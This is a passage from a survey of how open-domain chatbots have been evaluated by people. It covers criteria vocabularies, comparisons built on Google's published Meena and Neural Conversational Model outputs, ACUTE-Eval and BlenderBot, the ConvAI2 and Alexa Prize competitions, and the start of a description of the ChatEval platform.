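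Researchers can get around the problem by describing what judges assess without relying on names. *Disentangling the properties of human evaluation methods* (Belz, Mille and Howcroft, 2020) proposed a classification for working out which evaluations are comparable. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) is a form for recording how an experiment was run. Researchers record what type of quality they assessed, whether it concerned the form or the content of the output, and whether judges considered the output on its own or against something else, such as the input. If one team writes "fluency" and another "readability", but both record that judges checked whether a reply's form was correct, considering the reply on its own, readers can see that the two measured much the same thing.

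Detailed definitions can also make judges agree. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) describes a protocol for finding factual errors in generated texts, and judges who used it had high agreement. Each 300-word text took a judge 20 to 30 minutes and cost about 30 dollars to judge. Factual errors are also easier to define than what makes a conversation engaging.

### Whether the measures have converged since

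Surveys from 2025 and 2026 show little sign that researchers are settling on common measures. Yang and colleagues reviewed 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025, about a quarter of them on dialogue, and report that dialogue evaluation has become more diverse. Human judges now rate fluency and informativeness much less often, probably because current models rarely fail at them. Engagingness and appropriateness are now the qualities that most distinguish dialogue papers from the rest. Evaluations that use language models as judges have added criteria such as helpfulness and the absence of toxic content. BLEU is still the most common automatic metric for dialogue.

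Their counts for text generation as a whole show the same pattern. At the 2020 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 297 papers on text generation used 227 different criteria for human judges. At the 2025 conference, 1,096 papers used 1,050. The number of criteria per paper rose from 0.76 to 0.96, when it should have fallen if researchers were coming to share a vocabulary. Language models extracted these criteria, and some may be variant spellings of one name, so the counts may not be exact.

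Mei and colleagues also found that the qualities varied widely between studies. Relevance, coherence and fluency were still the most common in their 40 dialogue papers, so fluency is still in use even though it has declined. About half of all the papers gave a reason for their choice of qualities or procedure, and only a quarter cited earlier work in support. The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details Mei and colleagues looked for. A broader check of papers from 2023 to 2025 found no clear improvement over time.

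Part of the growth reflects what chatbots can now do. *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025), which reviews nearly 250 sources, covers memory, planning and tool use as well as reply quality. Few researchers would have tested a chatbot from 2018 on planning. *FACE* (2025), a paper on automatic evaluation, reports that more than 50 aspects have been proposed for conversational systems, and uses seven.

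A shared task can require all entrants to use the same list of qualities, as DSTC 12 did with its list of ten. Only four of the ten roughly match any of Finch and Choi's eight: relevance, empathy, proactivity and overall quality. The organisers, Mendonça and colleagues, published definitions of the ten qualities, but Elizabeth and colleagues, who entered the task, still suspected that annotators had understood the qualities differently.

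Researchers often have good reasons to design their own evaluations. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional writers to script natural conversations about everyday matters, such as choosing a phone. Language models then wrote alternative versions of individual turns, and five annotators compared each one with the writer's version. The annotators rated similarity of content on five levels and similarity of style on three, and said whether the new turn was reasonable, yes or no.

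Subasic and colleagues chose these scales after paid trials. Participants found five levels confusing for style, and they struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable. The team rejected pairwise comparison for that question because it concluded that forcing a choice would add noise and reduce agreement. This conclusion and Smith and colleagues' case for pairwise comparison can both be right, since two replies may both make sense while one is plainly more interesting. If so, a standard would need different forms of question for different qualities.

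## Two models outsiders could not run, the Neural Conversational Model and Meena

Researchers can only test chatbots they can run, even when they agree on what to measure. Google did not release two influential chatbots, the Neural Conversational Model of 2015 and Meena of 2020, but it published some of their replies. Both are long obsolete, but they show how far published replies can substitute for a working chatbot. Researchers now face the same problem with models that companies offer only through a paid service.

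### The Neural Conversational Model and its copies

In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) built a chatbot from a sequence-to-sequence model, a single neural network that reads a remark and then predicts the reply, both one word at a time. They trained it on 62 million sentences of film subtitles to predict each line from the one before, and wrote no rules of conversation. It answered correctly that a cat has four legs but incorrectly that a spider has three. It also answered that it was a lawyer when asked for its job, and a doctor when asked what it did.

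"A Neural Conversational Model" compared its model with CleverBot, a well-known chatbot on the web, on 200 questions the researchers picked. Four people judged each pair of answers and could declare a tie. A verdict counted if at least three of them agreed. The new model won 97 questions, CleverBot won 60, 20 were ties, and the judges disagreed on 23. The model therefore won 62% of the questions that had a winner. If the two had been evenly matched, a lead this large would turn up in about one test in 250.

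Vinyals and Le put the questions and answers online but did not release the model, so later researchers who wanted to show progress over it had to build their own version. Nearly all of them did, according to *ChatEval* (Sedoc, Ippolito and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a shared platform for comparing responses. These versions varied widely in quality. Sedoc and colleagues found none, whether their own or available online, that people judged to be as good as the original.

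A weak copy makes a new chatbot look better than it is. Suppose the same judges would give the original 3.4 out of 5, a team's copy of it 2.8 and the team's new chatbot 3.2. The team reports a gain of 0.4, although its chatbot is 0.2 worse than the original:

reported gain = gain over the original + shortfall of the copy = −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4

Suppose a second team makes a better copy, which scores 3.3, and a new chatbot, which scores 3.5. The team reports a gain of only 0.2, so its chatbot looks like a smaller advance than the first team's, even though it is better.

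A rebuilt baseline can be weaker than the original without any cheating, because a team naturally spends more effort on its own chatbot and may not have the original's data or computing power. The original network had two layers of 4,096 memory cells each, while the baselines that Sedoc and colleagues trained for their platform used the default settings of a public software package, with 512 units per layer. This difference may explain part of the baselines' shortfall.

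A team can avoid using a copy by comparing its own chatbot's answers to the 200 questions with the published ones. The published answers also made it possible to discover that the copies were worse than the original. But Sedoc and colleagues don't say how much worse, and the questions may favour the original because its developers picked them, so the copies might have done as well on a different list.

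### What Google published about Meena

Google trained Meena, a much larger network with 2.6 billion parameters, on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) also proposed a new way to score it, the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA). Crowdworkers judge whether each reply makes sense in context and, if it does, whether it is specific to that context. If one person says "I love tennis" and the other replies "That's nice", the reply is sensible but not specific, because it would suit many other remarks. A reply that mentions Roger Federer would be both. SSA is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

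The second question, whether a reply is specific, is meant to penalize chatbots that give safe, vague replies. Adiwardana and colleagues made a trivial program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Judges found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft. They found none of the trivial program's replies specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's, so its SSA was 35% and DialoGPT's was 51%.

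"Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot", the Meena paper, reports both a static and an interactive evaluation. The static one used 1,477 conversation openings of one to three turns, some taken from Vinyals and Le's questions. In the interactive one, people chatted about anything for 14 to 28 turns, and crowdworkers labelled each of the chatbot's replies.

| Interactive evaluation | Who held the conversations | Number of conversations | SSA |
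|---|---|---|---|
| People talking with each other | Company volunteers | 100 | 86% |
| Meena, full version | Crowdworkers | about 100 | 79% |
| Meena, basic version | Crowdworkers | about 100 | 72% |
| CleverBot | Crowdworkers | 195 | 56% |
| Mitsuku | Company volunteers | 100 | 56% |
| DialoGPT | Crowdworkers | 300 | 48% |
| XiaoIce | Company volunteers, in Mandarin | 119 | 31% |

Meena's lead is large, but Google had trouble getting fair versions of its rivals, just as outsiders had trouble getting access to Meena. Microsoft had released DialoGPT's network but not the program that turns its predictions into replies, so Adiwardana and colleagues wrote their own. The free web version of Mitsuku was not the one that had won prizes. The XiaoIce team told Google that it had probably tested a limited version, and that sharing one account among several volunteers had made the comparison even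 less fair.

CleverBot's results also cast some doubt on the 2015 comparison. It scored 56% in live conversation but only 44% on fixed openings, perhaps because it can steer a live conversation towards topics it handles well. It could not do that with Vinyals and Le's 200 separate questions, so their test may have understated how well it converses.

Google published conversations with Meena and with the other chatbots, as well as the conversations between volunteers. In the blog post *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote that the company would not offer a public demonstration yet because of unsolved problems with safety and bias, but that it might release the model in the coming months. Meena was still not open to public testing when *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (2022) appeared, so the study had to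 test BlenderBot instead, although it could use the published conversations between people.

Google also held back the 1,477 openings and the exact wording of the two questions, according to BlenderBot's developers. Other researchers could therefore use SSA but couldn't be sure that their scores were comparable with Google's. *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (2022) used it for a chatbot with a fixed role and found exact comparison with Meena's scores difficult, partly because the questions were phrased in a different language. The researchers measured people's scores again for comparison. Google itself soon changed the measure for a later chatbot. *LaMDA* (2022) adds a third quality, interestingness, for replies that are insightful, unexpected or witty.

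Without the model, outsiders also couldn't check the paper's most surprising claim, that perplexity predicts SSA. Across different versions of Meena, perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in interactive SSA. If that held generally, developers could skip much of their human testing. The BlenderBot team later found that its largest network had lower perplexity than its middle-sized one, but judges found the middle-sized one more engaging in 56% of comparisons. That result covers only two networks and measures engagingness rather than SSA, so it doesn't refute the claim about Meena, but it is a reason not to assume the claim applies to other chatbots.

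### How ACUTE-Eval works

A few months before Meena, three researchers at Facebook had developed a method that could make use of published conversations. Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, wanted to combine the advantages of pairwise comparison with those of judging whole conversations. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers collect conversations that people held with chatbot A and with chatbot B, or take conversations that somebody has already published.
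2. A crowdworker sees two whole conversations side by side, one with each chatbot. The chatbots' lines are in colour and the people's lines are in grey, because the verdict should concern only the chatbots.
3. The crowdworker answers one question by choosing A or B, with no option to declare a tie, and is asked to give a short reason.
4. The researchers throw out the answers of anyone who never gives a reason or who fails a check at the start. In the check, one conversation is between two people and the other involves a poor chatbot, and the crowdworker has to prefer the human speaker.
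5. They count the choices and apply a binomial test, which gives the probability of so large a lead if judges had no real preference.

The researchers chose the questions by experiment. For each of 13 wordings, about 20 crowdworkers judged the same pair of conversations, one of which was clearly worse. Agreement, the share who gave the most common answer, was 69.6% when they were asked which speaker was more boring and 86.7% for a longer question about which was interesting and which boring. The best wording for engagingness, "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", had 87.5% agreement. For humanness, the researchers chose "Which speaker sounds more human?", which had 76.9%. With 20 people, one changed answer moves the figure by five points, so the experiment could identify poor wordings but not distinguish between good ones. High agreement also doesn't guarantee that people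 understood a question as the researchers meant it.

Li and colleagues then compared seven chatbots from several earlier studies. Six came with published conversations, so the team had to collect new ones only for the seventh, the Polyencoder. A comparison limited to published conversations would have left out the Polyencoder, which turned out to be the most engaging of the seven.

To save money, researchers can also have a chatbot talk to itself and show judges those conversations. Most of the chatbots ranked the same as they did in conversations with people. The exception was a chatbot from Hugging Face, which soon produced nonsense when it talked to itself. Judges preferred it to a simple baseline 55% of the time in conversations with people, but only 26% in conversations with itself. Outsiders can't use this method on a closed chatbot because they can't run the program.

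### BlenderBot against Meena's published conversations

In April 2020, three months after Google's paper, *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan et al., 2020) used ACUTE-Eval to compare Facebook's BlenderBot with Meena. Crowdworkers held 100 conversations with each of several versions of BlenderBot, starting with "Hi!" and continuing for at least 14 turns, as in Google's set-up. Judges then compared these with the Meena conversations Google had published. They found the version with 2.7 billion parameters more engaging than Meena 75% of the time and more human 65% of the time. Chance alone would produce leads that large less than 1% of the time.

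Roller and colleagues also compared both chatbots with Google's published conversations between people. Judges found BlenderBot more engaging than the human speaker 49% of the time, and Meena more engaging than the human speaker 28% of the time. The researchers did not believe that BlenderBot was nearly as good as a person. They pointed out that short conversations between strangers hide a chatbot's repetitiveness, factual mistakes and inability to remember earlier conversations.

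Much of BlenderBot's lead depended on a setting that made the program keep writing until each reply had at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Roller and colleagues tested the same network with and without this minimum.

| | Average length of a reply, in tokens | Chosen over Meena as more engaging | Chosen over Meena as more human |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot with a minimum length | 21.3 | 75% | 65% |
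| BlenderBot without a minimum length | 9.5 | 50% | 46% |
| Meena | 10.4 | | |

When BlenderBot's replies were about as long as Meena's, judges had no clear preference. The win is still valid, since people may well enjoy longer replies and Facebook was entitled to choose a good setting. But a reader might conclude that Facebook had trained a better network, when Google might have closed much of the gap by making Meena write more. Anyone with access to Meena could have tested this in an afternoon, but the published conversations aren't enough because they record Meena only at the settings Google chose. The 75% was also the best result among the nine versions that Facebook compared with Meena, and the highest of nine results probably overstates BlenderBot's advantage somewhat.

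Google chose which conversations to publish, and Roller and colleagues note that it had removed some toxic ones, which may have affected the result. If Meena had behaved badly in those, removing them helped Meena, and BlenderBot's true lead was larger. Facebook filtered its own conversations by a different rule, dropping any in which a safety program flagged something the crowdworker had written.

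The number of published conversations also matters, but Roller and colleagues don't report it. Google held about 100 with each chatbot, and its paper quotes a published one numbered 48, so there were probably between 48 and 100. The same conversation may have appeared in several comparisons. A binomial test treats every verdict as independent, but if a few of Meena's conversations were unusually dull, Meena would have lost a vote each time one came up. With so few conversations, the test understates the uncertainty.

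The two companies' accounts also differ on who had talked with Meena. Adiwardana and colleagues describe them as crowdworkers. Roller and colleagues say they were employees who knew which chatbot they were talking to, citing greetings such as "Hi Meena!". Both may be right if Google scored one set of conversations and published another. Employees might have been lenient with their company's chatbot or tried harder to make it fail, so it is hard to say which company this favoured.

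The two groups of people seem to have behaved differently, since those talking with Meena wrote an average of 8.2 tokens per message and those talking with BlenderBot wrote 16.3. Roller and colleagues connect longer messages with greater interest in the conversation. But one version of BlenderBot gave slightly shorter replies than Meena and was judged no more engaging, and crowdworkers still wrote it 11.3 tokens per message. At least part of the difference may therefore come from the people themselves. BlenderBot also had an invented personality and, in a third of its conversations, a topic to talk about.

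An outside group, Li, Arnold and colleagues (2021), soon repeated the comparison in *LEGOEval*, which presents a toolkit for running such tests. They collected 114 judgements and found BlenderBot ahead of Meena by 72% to 28% for engagingness and 68% to 32% for humanness. With that many judgements, each figure could be off by about eight or nine points, so both are consistent with Facebook's. The team reports collecting new conversations only with a smaller version of BlenderBot, so here it repeated only the judging. A second set of judges can show that the first was not unusual, but if Meena's published conversations were unrepresentative, they would mislead both groups in the same way.

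Later in 2020, *Multi-Modal Open-Domain Dialogue* used the published conversations to compare Meena with a Facebook chatbot that can also discuss images. Judges preferred the Facebook chatbot 63% of the time for engagingness and 64% for humanness. Because Google had published these conversations, three groups of researchers could include Meena in their comparisons even though none of them could run it.

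Still, anyone can ask a new chatbot Vinyals and Le's 200 questions, but nobody can repeat Meena's conversations with it. Google could have allowed direct comparison by publishing its 1,477 openings with Meena's replies. Roller and colleagues concluded that releasing a model is the most reliable way to give others full insight into it, and they released BlenderBot's networks, code and conversations.

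### Models that disappear

Companies now sell access to many models, but they can withdraw or replace them, whether researchers are testing them as chatbots or using them as judges. Outsiders then cannot run the original model, just as they could not run Meena. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which compares the one-word answers of 105 language models, reports that nobody can measure retired models through commercial channels any more. The paper was published with every answer collected, including about 80,000 from the main test, which ran 96 prompts eight times on each model.

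*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) published all the responses from version 1.13.0 so that researchers can measure later versions against it. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) found that incomplete records of model versions and data collection made it harder to reconstruct earlier evaluations. Neither study is about open-ended conversation, but a chatbot's replies can also serve as a baseline for later versions if they come with enough such information. A few lines of it would settle the disagreement over who talked with Meena.

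Researchers outside dialogue have been asking for fuller records for some time. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argued that average scores and missing data limit what readers can understand. They want developers to release a model's result on every test item, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Study rethinking how we report AI research*. In VentureBeat's *Rethinking AI benchmarks*, Burnell said that a 90th-percentile score on a bar exam is not enough to decide whether to trust ChatGPT with legal work, because the mistakes might all be on tasks that matter.

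Item-by-item results for a chatbot would include every prompt, reply and judge's verdict. Readers could then see, for instance, whether the chatbot won on factual questions but lost on personal ones.

The problem has received little attention compared with others. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviewed 257 papers on evaluation from 1981 to 2024, and only 24 dealt with how researchers report results. The others mostly concerned test data, metrics and the design of comparisons.

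Two projects from 2026 offer shared places for such results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, a repository that links each response to the test item that prompted it. It sets few limits on the form of items and responses, so it could probably hold conversations as well as exam questions. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a common format that records who ran an evaluation, which model they tested, with what settings, and how they computed the score. Including the responses is optional, which makes it easier to add old results, but a complete record may then contain nothing for an outsider to judge. A third paper, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), proposes that reports state which conditions make a result unsuitable for comparison with others. Such a statement would have been useful for BlenderBot and Meena.

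### Why developers withhold outputs

Some reasons for not publishing are commercial. Google's published conversations allowed Facebook to announce within three months that it had a better chatbot. A company that publishes nothing avoids such comparisons and keeps rivals from training their own models on its chatbot's replies. Researchers can do little about this by setting a good example. Melanie Mitchell, one of Burnell's co-authors, acknowledged to the Santa Fe Institute that new publication habits have limited effect when industry does so much of the development.

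Privacy is a better reason, at least for live conversations. People tell chatbots about their families, health and work. Before Vinyals and Le trained a version of their model on chats with a company's computer helpdesk, they removed common names, numbers and full web addresses. Someone who mentions a rare illness and a small employer could still be identified. Researchers can ask for consent to publish before the conversation starts, but people who know that strangers will read it may talk differently. Replies to invented prompts mostly avoid the problem, because no user has revealed anything.

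Toxic replies are awkward to publish too, and Google removed some. But leaving out a chatbot's worst conversations will make readers think it behaves better than it does. The company could at least say how many conversations it removed and which speaker was at fault, so readers can judge how much the omission matters.

File size is rarely a good reason to withhold text, since a hundred short conversations take up far less space than a photograph. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) leaves the full transcripts out of its accompanying files because they exceeded a size limit, and offers them on request. Readers can get them only while the author still has the files and answers messages. The team that tested Jev put the responses in Zenodo, a public archive.

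The hardest objection to answer is that published tests leak into training data. Dhar and colleagues explain that a model trained on the test may score higher without being any better, and that if developers don't disclose their training data, outsiders can't easily tell whether this has happened. Vinyals and Le's questions have been online since 2015, so any model trained on web text may have been trained on them. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) puts a canary string, a distinctive piece of text, in each data file it releases. This keeps the files out of training only if developers choose to search for the string and exclude them.

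To guard against leakage, researchers can keep some questions secret for future tests and still publish replies to the rest. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) archives its logs for readers to check but holds back a set of unused test items. However, only the original team can run the secret part, so everyone else has to trust its report of how a new model did.

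## Two competitions with live users, ConvAI2 and the Alexa Prize

Competition organisers can test every chatbot the same way and exclude any team that refuses to submit a working system. Two competitions of the late 2010s did this with live conversations. Researchers from Facebook, Microsoft and four universities ran ConvAI2 in 2018. They published its data and code but discarded the ratings from live volunteers. Amazon, which launched the Alexa Prize in 2016, collected hundreds of thousands of ratings and reported that they were consistent, but nobody outside the company could check this. Current models have long surpassed the chatbots in both competitions.

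### The ConvAI2 task

*The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) describes the organisers' aim as creating a standard evaluation tool that would make chatbots directly comparable. The first ConvAI, in 2017, had asked people to discuss Wikipedia passages with chatbots, and some participants found this dull. The organisers chose small talk between strangers for the second competition.

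The training data, Persona-Chat, came from pairs of crowdworkers. Each received a profile of at least five sentences, such as "I like to ski" or "I have four children", and the two had to get to know each other while playing these characters. The training set had 17,878 conversations. In the competition, each chatbot also received a profile and had to stick to it.

Twenty-three teams submitted programs, which the organisers ran themselves. They first computed three automatic scores on 1,015 unpublished conversations:

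- Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the recorded replies (lower is better).
- Hits@1 is how often a chatbot picks out the recorded reply from 20 candidates, the other 19 of which are random.
- F1 measures how many words the chatbot's reply shares with the recorded one.

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the chatbot's reply + words in the recorded reply)

The organisers ranked each team by its best placing on any of the three scores and invited the top seven to the human evaluation, but one dropped out. Crowdworkers chatted with the remaining six teams' chatbots for four to six turns each and rated how much they enjoyed the conversation from 1 to 4. Each chatbot received 100 ratings.

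### How the filter almost removed the winner

| Chatbot | Place on automatic scores | Perplexity | Hits@1 (%) | F1 (%) | Crowdworkers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | 6 | – | 17.1 | 17.8 | 3.11 |
| Hugging Face | 1 | 16.3 | 80.7 | 19.5 | 2.68 |
| Little Baby | 7 | – | 64.8 | – | 2.44 |
| Organisers' baseline | not ranked | – | 55.2 | 11.9 | 2.44 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 5 | 29.9 | 13.8 | 16.9 | 2.33 |
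| Happy Minions | 3 | 29.0 | – | 16.0 | 1.92 |
| ADAPT Centre | 2 | 31.4 | – | 18.4 | 1.60 |

Crowdworkers in ConvAI2 gave conversations between people a score of 3.48. The winning system, Lost in Conversation, had ranked sixth on the automatic scores, and the team that ranked second on those scores came last in the crowdworkers' ratings.

Lost in Conversation reached the final only because it had the third-best F1, and F1 was a very poor measure. During the automatic stage, the organisers discovered that a program that always answers "i am you to do and your is like" would score 19.6%, higher than any entrant. Its words are so common that the recorded reply nearly always contains at least one of them. In one Persona-Chat conversation, a speaker mentions eating Cheetos and the recorded reply is "Good choice. Do you watch Game of Thrones?" The nonsense sentence shares "do" and "you" with that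 reply, for an F1 of 4/17, or 24%, while a sensible answer such as "Those are my favourite snack" shares no words with it and scores zero.

The organisers could reasonably have dropped F1 at that point, but doing so would have eliminated the eventual winner, which had no perplexity score and ranked only eighth on hits@1.

The baseline's results are even clearer evidence against the filter. If it had been an entrant, it would have come fourth on hits@1 but far down on F1, and so missed the top seven. Yet crowdworkers rated it level with the third-placed finalist and above three other finalists. Some of the 16 teams that the filter removed may have been just as good, but crowdworkers never rated them.

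The risk of filtering out the best chatbot depends on how closely the metric follows people's ratings. A metric unrelated to those ratings would rank the best of 23 chatbots in the top seven 30% of the time (7/23). With a correlation of 0.5 and normally distributed scores, this would rise to about 70%. Ji and colleagues object to ConvAI2's filter because of this risk.

Dinan and colleagues reply that choosing finalists without automatic metrics would have been very difficult. Human ratings cost money, but crowdworkers held 600 conversations with the six finalists, and dividing that number among all 23 entrants would have given each one 26. That is too few to pick a winner, but probably enough to identify the weakest chatbots.

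The organisers also looked into why Hugging Face lost despite leading on every automatic score. Two of them reread a sample of its conversations and the winner's without knowing which chatbot was which, and both preferred the winner. In their notes, they complained that Hugging Face asked too many questions. In its 100 conversations, it began a reply with a word like "what" or "where" 107 times, while people did so 12 times. The three metrics could not detect this because they score one reply at a time, following a conversation between two people rather than the chatbot's own earlier remarks.

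The human evaluation was also poorly suited to detecting repetition across conversations. Only 86% of Lost in Conversation's replies were unique across its conversations, compared with 97% for Hugging Face. Dinan and colleagues suspect that users would tire of the repetition, but that conversations of four to six turns were too short for it to matter.

### Why the organisers discarded the volunteers' ratings

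ConvAI2 also let volunteers chat with the leading entrants through Facebook Messenger and Telegram. This was closer to how people use chatbots, and the organisers had planned to count the results. But many of the conversations were senseless or offensive, or ignored the instructions. One volunteer typed little except "Bye" and gave the chatbot 5 out of 5, while another had a sensible conversation about dogs and hockey and gave a 4. The organisers had no systematic way to separate the good conversations from the bad, so they discounted all the volunteers' ratings and let the crowdworkers decide.

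Spam of this kind, like careless judging, favours no chatbot if users are assigned to chatbots at random, but it shrinks the differences between their average ratings. If half of all ratings have nothing to do with the chatbot, the gap between two chatbots' averages is half as large, and an evaluator needs roughly four times as many ratings to detect it. ConvAI2 might therefore have been able to use its volunteers' ratings if it had collected many more, as Amazon did for the Alexa Prize.

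### Ratings from Alexa users

For the Alexa Prize, university teams built "socialbots", chatbots that talk aloud through Amazon's voice assistant. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018) describes the first competition, in which 15 socialbots went live. Anyone in the United States with an Alexa device could say "Alexa, let's chat" and reach one of them at random, without being told which. When the user ended the conversation, Alexa asked how they felt about speaking with the socialbot again, on a scale from 1 to 5 stars. Many people answered with fractions such as "three and a half", so Amazon changed the system to accept them.

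These ratings were noisy too. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) reports that users rated fewer than half of the 2017 conversations, and that some clearly bad ones got good ratings. *Athena 2.0* (2021), a paper on a later entrant, reports that people often started a chat by accident and left after a turn or two, and that some of them still rated it.

Users' ratings could also reward the wrong things. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018) reports that in 2017, teams twice added games and quizzes to get higher ratings and longer conversations. Both times Amazon told the teams to remove them, and it banned games and quizzes the following year.

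Amazon's researchers wanted measures that would show why one socialbot was better than another. In *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, Venkatesh and colleagues compared several such measures with average user ratings.

| Quality | How Amazon measured it | Correlation with user ratings |
|---|---|---|
| User experience | Average rating from people who had talked with the same socialbot at least twice | 0.93 |
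| Engagement | Average rating from Alexa users recruited to judge engagement | 0.93 |
| Engagement | Median length of a conversation in time | 0.81 |
| Coherence | Share of replies that annotators marked as wrong, irrelevant or inappropriate | −0.88 |
| Depth | Average number of turns in a row on one subject | 0.73 |
| Diversity | Number of different topic words | 0.07 |
| Coverage | How evenly conversations and ratings were spread over subjects | 0.24 |

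The last two correlations are not statistically significant. The figure for length also calls for caution, because *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* found no relation between the length of a conversation and its rating. Both results can be right, since better socialbots may hold longer conversations on average even though the length of any one conversation is a poor predictor of how much the user liked it.

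Amazon then combined the measures. In an example from Venkatesh and colleagues, a socialbot earns a point on each of ten measures if it is within the margin of error of the two socialbots that users rated highest. The total had a correlation of 0.66 with user ratings, and the paper concludes that it could replace them. This argument is weak because the user ratings supply one of the ten points and also decide which two socialbots set the standard, so some correlation is guaranteed. The share of bad replies alone correlated more strongly with the ratings than the total did.

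### How many ratings it takes to separate two socialbots

Lee and colleagues cite Venkatesh and colleagues for their claim that a significant result takes thousands of live conversations. Venkatesh and colleagues don't give such a number, but they do report that ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, which is enough to work one out. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of d stars at the usual 5% significance level, each socialbot needs about

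n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / d² ≈ 35 / d²

ratings. The last column of this table assumes that 20% of users leave a rating, as *Athena 2.0* reports.

| Gap between two socialbots | Ratings needed for each | Conversations needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 stars | 140 | 700 |
| 0.2 stars | 880 | 4,400 |
| 0.1 stars | 3,500 | 17,500 |

So Lee and colleagues are right about small gaps, though a few hundred rated conversations are enough to detect a large one. The Athena team collected about 38,000 rated conversations in a year, enough to detect a gap of 0.03 stars between its chatbot and a rival with as many ratings. A university lab that pays for 100 conversations with each chatbot could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.6 stars or more, if its judges' ratings varied as much as those of Alexa's users.

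### What outsiders could check

Amazon's main evidence that the public's ratings were reliable was their agreement with ratings from its own employees. More than a thousand employees volunteered to talk with the 15 socialbots, also at random and without knowing which was which, and rated how coherent and engaging the conversations were. Ram and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between the employees' ranking and the public's, although the employees' ratings were 20% lower on average. Amazon chose two finalists by public ratings alone and used the employees' ratings to help choose the third.

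With 15 socialbots, a 95% interval for that correlation is about 0.80 to 0.98, so the two groups very probably agreed on the broad order. But Ram and colleagues describe the early socialbots as highly variable in quality, which makes it easy for two groups to agree on which are good and which are terrible. The correlation doesn't show that they would have agreed on the top three, the ranking that decides a competition.

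Ji and colleagues object that Amazon released neither its data nor its evaluation methods, and didn't say how many judgements the correlation was based on. They think such results will have little impact until other researchers can replicate them. Their complaint about methods is a little harsh, since Amazon's papers describe the question, the random assignment and the choice of finalists, but their complaint about data is fair. For instance, Venkatesh and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.93 and ratings 20% lower, but for a group of more than 2,000 recruited Alexa users, and elsewhere in the same paper the correlation is 0.90. With the ratings, other researchers could quickly check whether these were two groups that happened to give the same figures or one group that Amazon's researchers described in two ways.

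Ram and colleagues don't explain why Amazon kept the conversations private. Privacy is the obvious guess, because people were talking aloud at home, often without having planned to. Amazon anonymised even the collection of common remarks it gave the competing teams, and pooled them across all users and socialbots. But privacy would hardly have prevented Amazon from publishing each socialbot's average rating and number of ratings.

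### What became of the two competitions

Other researchers have continued to use material from ConvAI2. The winning chatbot's code is public, so new chatbots can still be tested against it. Ji and colleagues used the competition's setting for the ten chatbots in their study. The organisers even published the volunteers' conversations that they had refused to count, and *Detecting Bot-Generated Text by Characterizing Linguistic Accommodation in Human-Bot Interactions* (2021) used them to train a program that recognises when one speaker is a bot. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue includes *conv_ai_2*, which has 3,495 examples of conversations between people and bots with quality labels. The entry lists "no known license", so cautious companies might avoid using the data.

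Amazon gave user ratings and conversations only to Alexa Prize entrants, which let Finch and Choi re-rate 100 conversations with their own team's chatbot. Everyone else has to rely on published averages, which are hard to compare even from one year to the next because users come to expect more. To account for this in 2018, Amazon sent some users to the 2017 winner, with updated information. All three 2018 finalists got higher ratings than the old winner did in the same period, the best of them by more than 5%. This comparison, which only Amazon could have run, is the most convincing evidence of progress from either competition.

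The averages alone can be misleading. Khatri and colleagues give an average rating of 3.61 for 2018. In the fifth challenge, which ended in 2023, teams could use a language model with 20 billion parameters, yet the highest seven-day average for any socialbot was 3.50, according to *Advancing open domain dialog*, Amazon's paper on that challenge. This is probably because people had become harder to impress, not because socialbots had become worse, but confirming that would require another rerun of an old winner.

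That was the last of Amazon's competitions in open-ended conversation. CTU (2025), the Czech university whose team had entered all of them, reports that their successor, the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, is about secure software development. The challenge's second round, scheduled in ACL's *Call for Proposals* for December 2025 to October 2026, was about trusted software agents.

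## ChatEval, a shared platform for comparing responses

A competition can compare only the chatbots entered before its deadline. In 2018, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania introduced ChatEval, a permanent website that could keep comparing new chatbots with old ones. Anyone could run a chatbot on a fixed list of prompts and upload its replies, and for about seven dollars crowdworkers would compare them with another chatbot's. There is little sign that other teams submitted their chatbots, but organisers of later competitions reused the platform's data.

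Sedoc and colleagues built ChatEval because human evaluation was fragmented. Most chatbot papers reported human judgements, but few published their prompts, and almost none released their model's trained parameters. Almost no two papers by different authors used the same evaluation set or procedure. Researchers therefore compared new chatbots not with each other's but with their own copies of the Neural Conversational Model, which were usually poor. Sedoc and colleagues give no counts for these claims, but Finch and Choi found similar variety in their survey a year later.

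### From upload to baseline

A submission to ChatEval went through six steps:

1. The researchers ran their chatbot on at least one of ChatEval's evaluation sets and uploaded the replies as a text file. They added a description and could also link to their code and trained parameters.
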